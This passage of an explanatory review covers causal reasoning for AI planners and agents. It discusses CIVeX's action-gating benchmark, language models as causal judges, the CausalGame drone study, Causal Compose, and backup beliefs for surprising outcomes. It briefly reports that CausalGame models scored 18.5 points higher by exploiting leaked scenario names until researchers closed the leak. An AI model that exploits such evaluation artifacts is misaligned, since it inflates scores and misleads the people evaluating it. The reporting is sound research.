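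Rovai proves that the chance of executing a harmful action is at most 5% if the graph is correct, the log contains comparable cases with and without the action, and the lower bound is valid.

The main test has 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of work, including service restarts. In 1,050 of them, any hidden common cause is fairly weak. In the other 840, it is strong enough to make harmful actions look helpful and vice versa. A method gains utility by executing helpful actions and refusing harmful ones, so refusing everything still earns a positive score.

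| Method | Harmful actions executed (weak) | Utility (weak) | Harmful actions executed (strong) | Utility (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effect | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Follows the trend in the log | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
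| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |

When confounding was weak, following the trend in the log gave the right answer every time and beat CIVeX, which missed some helpful actions because it was cautious. When confounding was strong, following the trend did worse than refusing every action. A planner that can't tell how strong the confounding is has to weigh the modest, steady loss from caution against the occasional large loss from following the trend.

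CIVeX's whole advantage under strong confounding came from experiments. Without them, it refused every action. It used its causal graph to determine when it needed an experiment, and the benchmark then supplied perfect data from a randomised trial, without the delay and losses of a real one.

Rovai also tested wrong graphs by marking some recorded causes as hidden. CIVeX still executed no harmful actions, but this kind of error only makes it more cautious. Rovai didn't test the dangerous error, a graph that leaves out a real hidden cause, which would lead CIVeX to approve a biased estimate.

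Two further tests used data from outside the benchmark. One combined real records of infants with simulated treatment outcomes. Treating every infant would have harmed 6.5% of them, while CIVeX approved a harmful treatment in 0.13% of cases. The other used an online shop's recommendation logs and measured items' true popularity from random displays. Half of the items approved on raw click rates were bad choices, compared with none of those CIVeX approved. But both methods classified 56.2% of items correctly, because CIVeX missed many good ones.

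### Language models as judges of cause and effect

The two Claude models in the table received the same graph and a summary of the same log, with instructions to execute an action only if the lower bound was not negative. When Opus had to answer in one word, it approved harmful actions in 10.2% of the strongly confounded cases. When it could reason before answering and had two worked examples, it approved none, but it executed helpful actions in only 20% of cases, compared with 39% for CIVeX. The graph marked where a hidden cause was, so the test measures how well the models apply the distinction between seeing and doing, not whether they would think of it unprompted.

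*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 language models a harder problem without a graph. Each model designed a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine and the antenna. It could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers tested on 1,000 drones.

In one family of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help enemies find the drone, so most of the drones that return have damaged antennas. Protecting antennas brings more drones down, though someone who looked only at the returning drones might conclude that antennas need more protection. In another family, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude seems to affect failure more than it does.

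The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs achieve 78–85%. Choosing protection levels at random gave 52%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its ordinary setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest. When Chen and colleagues removed the bias towards surviving drones from the data, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

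The models' written explanations were worse than their designs. Three other language models graded the explanations and gave 87–92% of sessions a zero on each criterion for causal reasoning. In about a tenth of the sessions on the antenna problem, a model tried a suitably weak antenna and then went back to a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.5 did this after a weak antenna had given 70% survival.

The models may not have failed because they confused seeing with doing. They were running their own experiments, and with 20 drones in a batch, the measured survival rate for a design with a true rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Even a model that understood causation perfectly could abandon a good design after one unlucky batch. A cleaner test would give a model the same log twice, saying once that the past actions were chosen at random and once that they were chosen for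 a hidden reason, and check whether its choice changes.

Chen and colleagues also found that the software connecting the models to the simulator had unintentionally revealed the names of the scenarios, one of which contained the words "trap" and "shift". Models that picked up the name survived 18.5 percentage points more often on average, until the researchers closed the leak.

### Giving a language agent a causal graph

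If language models seldom work out the causes for themselves, a designer can supply them. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, built a system called Causal Compose that learns how an agent's tools affect one another, for example how a change to a payment affects a shipment. It then checks each action's prerequisites and predicted effects before the agent takes it. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

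| Agent's model of the world | Household tasks | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Learned from sequences of past events | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

On airline tasks, agents that had the true graph did worse than agents with a model learned from sequences. In a separate test, drawing the agent's attention to its current goal raised success with the true graph from 45% to 75%. Some of Causal Compose's advantage may therefore come from better prompting. Song and Cai describe most of these results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

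A separate test used a synthetic model with a hidden common cause. As the hidden cause became stronger, the squared error of the sequence model rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed at 0.04. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that Causal Compose would find the right graph in a real system. Causal Compose keeps a link between two tools after a single successful check, which helps it avoid missing real links but doesn't stop it from accepting false ones.

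Checking the graph can also help. In *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose causal links in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, and a second program used the links to learn to play. To test whether trees provide wood, for instance, the researchers surrounded the player with trees, had it chop one, and checked its wood supply. After a million steps, the full system scored 18.9%. Without these checks it scored 14.7%, no better than the 14.9% it scored without the graph.

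However, the paper's formal rule for these checks is wrong. It rejects a causal link from X to Y if P(Y given do(X)) equals P(Y given X), but that equality means only that Y is equally likely whether X is observed or brought about by intervention. If chopping a tree always yields wood, both probabilities are 1, and the rule would reject a real link. The rule should compare doing X with not doing it, which is closer to what the tree example does.

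A planner with a correct causal graph also needs correct probabilities. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if a model has the wrong probabilities for ordinary observations, its answers about interventions aren't guaranteed to be right, even if its causal knowledge is correct. Suppose a language model knows the server graph and how restarts affect each kind of server, but thinks that 5% of servers are faulty instead of 20%. It will estimate a 6.75% chance of an outage with a restart and 8.75% without. With the usual utilities, restarting scores −11.75 and leaving the server alone −8.75, so the model wrongly leaves the server alone.

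### When the impossible happens

Sometimes an intervention has a result that the planner's causal model gave probability zero. Bayes' rule then fails, because it would have to divide by zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, suggest giving the planner backup beliefs. It starts with probabilities for several causal models, and after each intervention it does the following:

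1. It discards every model that could not have produced the result.
2. If some of the models it believed in remain, it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. If none remain, it switches to its backup probabilities for the models that could have produced the result, and updates those in the same way.

In one example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, but they also breed them for the money, and some escape. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. His model can't explain the extra snakes, so he switches to one that includes breeding, and then withdraws the bounty.

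This works because the example gives the governor the true model as his backup. For a real planner, an engineer has to provide the alternatives. If a server appears to go down after a restart that should have been perfectly safe, perhaps the restart overloaded another service, the command never ran, or the monitor is broken. Halpern and colleagues assume that the planner knows what it did and what it saw, so the last two explanations would need their own variables. A planner could also give every listed model some probability from the start. It then wouldn't need the backup beliefs for any result that a listed model allows, but it still couldn't find the true explanation if that was missing from the list.

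A planner may also never get a surprise that would make it revise its beliefs. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never has a reason to change its mind. Similarly, a planner that restarts a server at every alarm never finds out what would happen if it waited.

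If results are partly random, the planner may never settle on one action. Suppose it believes that one of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay out 50% of the time. If it keeps pulling the right lever, it will come to believe that the left one is better, and after enough pulls of the left lever it will switch back. It will keep switching forever, and since no single result is impossible under either model, it will never turn to its backup beliefs. To notice the problem, it would have to check whether either model fits its whole record.

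Halpern and colleagues' remedy for complacency is to let the planner allow for surprises that it can't describe. It assigns each action a probability s of producing one, and gives such a discovery a value v:

value of an action = s × v + (1 − s) × the value its present models predict

Suppose the ritual is worth 9 a day and each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, so that performing it forever is worth 90. The tribe believes that skipping it once would reduce this to 81. If the tribe thinks skipping has a 10% chance of revealing something new, and otherwise expects no surprises, it should skip the ritual only if the discovery would be worth more than 171. A planner that already expects to do well will therefore rarely experiment. The discovery's value, v, is a guess about something the planner can't yet imagine, so the planner can't estimate it from logs.
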